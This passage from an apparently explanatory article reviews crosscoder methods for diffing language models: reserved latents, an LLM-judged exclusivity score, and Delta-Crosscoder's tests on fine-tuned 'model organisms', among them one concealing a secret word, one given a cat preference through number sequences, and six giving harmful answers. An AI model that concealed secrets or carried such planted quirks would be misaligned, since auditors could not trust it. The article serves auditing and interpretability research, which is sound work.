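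The reserved latents also produced more false positives. Some represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. This is expected given the failure of separate selection, since each model can fill its reserved entries with its own copy of a shared concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept the extra false positives, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false lead. Their argument depends on having a good way to check, and decoder norms can no longer help because every reserved latent has a Δnorm of exactly 0 or 1, whatever it represents.

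For real models they therefore devised an exclusivity score. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, and use it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steer each model's text generation by adding the original vector to one model's activations and the translated vector to the other's. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the effects from 1 (the same) to 5 (completely different). In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserved latents' scores clustered near 5. The standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents split into two groups, with many scoring 1. Shared latents scored nearly the same in both designs.

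A high score can also mean that the translation failed. In one of the paper's examples, a latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent received the maximum score of 5, although Qwen surely has some representation of islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity refers to a representation, not to a model's knowledge. They also report that most latents flagged as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

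The design is least proven for comparisons of base and chat models. The paper's preliminary experiments on a model and its fine-tuned version produced "mirror features", a problem the paper traces to earlier work, including Anthropic's note. The name suggests matching exclusive latents in both models, which would be another case of Latent Decoupling.

### Adding the difference to the crosscoder loss

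Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) presented a crosscoder designed specifically for fine-tuning in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They studied narrow fine-tuning, which changes one specific behaviour and alters the activations only slightly. A latent for such a change barely improves the reconstruction, so it is especially disadvantaged against shared latents.

Delta-Crosscoder adds the squared error on the difference to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.005. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and excludes them from the new term, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. It keeps BatchTopK but gives the shared latents a larger budget. The training text also includes both models' responses to general prompts. Every response is run through both models, which is meant to bring out tokens where the fine-tuning matters.

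Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Two held a false belief, one concealed a secret word, one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, and six gave harmful answers after training on bad advice. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that activated on related text and changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering.

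Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five with k = 200 and four with k = 400. (The paper's discussion gives four for both.) Doubling k did not help. But the dictionaries had only about 10,000 to 20,000 latents, compared with 73,728 in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, and by Anthropic's argument a small dictionary makes the competition for entries worse.

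The test measures whether a method finds the planted change, but it is weaker evidence of how many of the method's other candidates are false. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive only when a method finds no working latent for a model, which is a miss. They examined the three highest-ranked latents for each model, and in most settings only the first had a systematic effect.

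They also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two decoder norms of each latent differed by no more than about 3%, so the method did not produce a false difference. This is an easy test, since identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would use two models that differ only through harmless fine-tuning.

### New concepts and old concepts in new contexts

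Even a latent that passes the Latent Scaling tests may not represent a new concept. Suppose the base model uses a direction to represent refusal when a character in a story turns down a request, and fine-tuning makes the chat model use the same direction when a user asks for something harmful. A crosscoder can learn a chat-only latent for the harmful requests. Latent Scaling uses only tokens where that latent is active, and the base model doesn't use the direction on those tokens. Both ratios are then close to zero and the latent counts as chat-specific, although the base model already had the direction. Minder and colleagues call their inability to separate these cases a significant limitation and leave the problem to future work.

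The absence of twin latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder is partial evidence against the simplest kind of reuse, in which fine-tuning merely extends an existing direction to new contexts. If that had happened, the dictionary should often contain another latent for the old use, pointing the same way. But the base model could still build the same concept from several directions, or use one that the dictionary doesn't cover.

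Steering the base model gives evidence for reuse in narrower cases. When Kassem and colleagues added the latent for false baking advice to the base model's activations, it endorsed the false claim too. The latents for harmful answers also worked in the base model, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that it already had the capability, which was normally inactive. At the least, the base model's later layers responded to these directions before fine-tuning.

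The same distinction affects whether a crosscoder is needed. Latent Scaling requires only a latent's activations and decoder vector, which an ordinary autoencoder trained on the chat model also provides. When Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, they found many more chat-specific latents than with the crosscoder. These latents were highly interpretable and active about as often as shared ones. Training an autoencoder on one model gives no double reward for shared concepts, so the frequency problem doesn't arise. But the selected latents recovered about as little of the KL gap as the crosscoder's did, and much less than those of the autoencoder trained on differences.

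This simpler method falls short on reused concepts because an ordinary autoencoder tends to have one latent for all uses of a concept. If that latent is active on 1,000 tokens and the base model uses the concept equally strongly on 700 of them, the ratio is 0.7 and the latent looks shared. The average hides the change that fine-tuning made on the other 300 tokens. A crosscoder can learn a separate chat-only latent for those 300 tokens, with a ratio near zero. The results on Gemma give little reason to prefer a crosscoder for listing concepts that the base model lacks. Its remaining advantage is that it can find old concepts that the chat model applies in new places, although it cannot tell them apart from new concepts.
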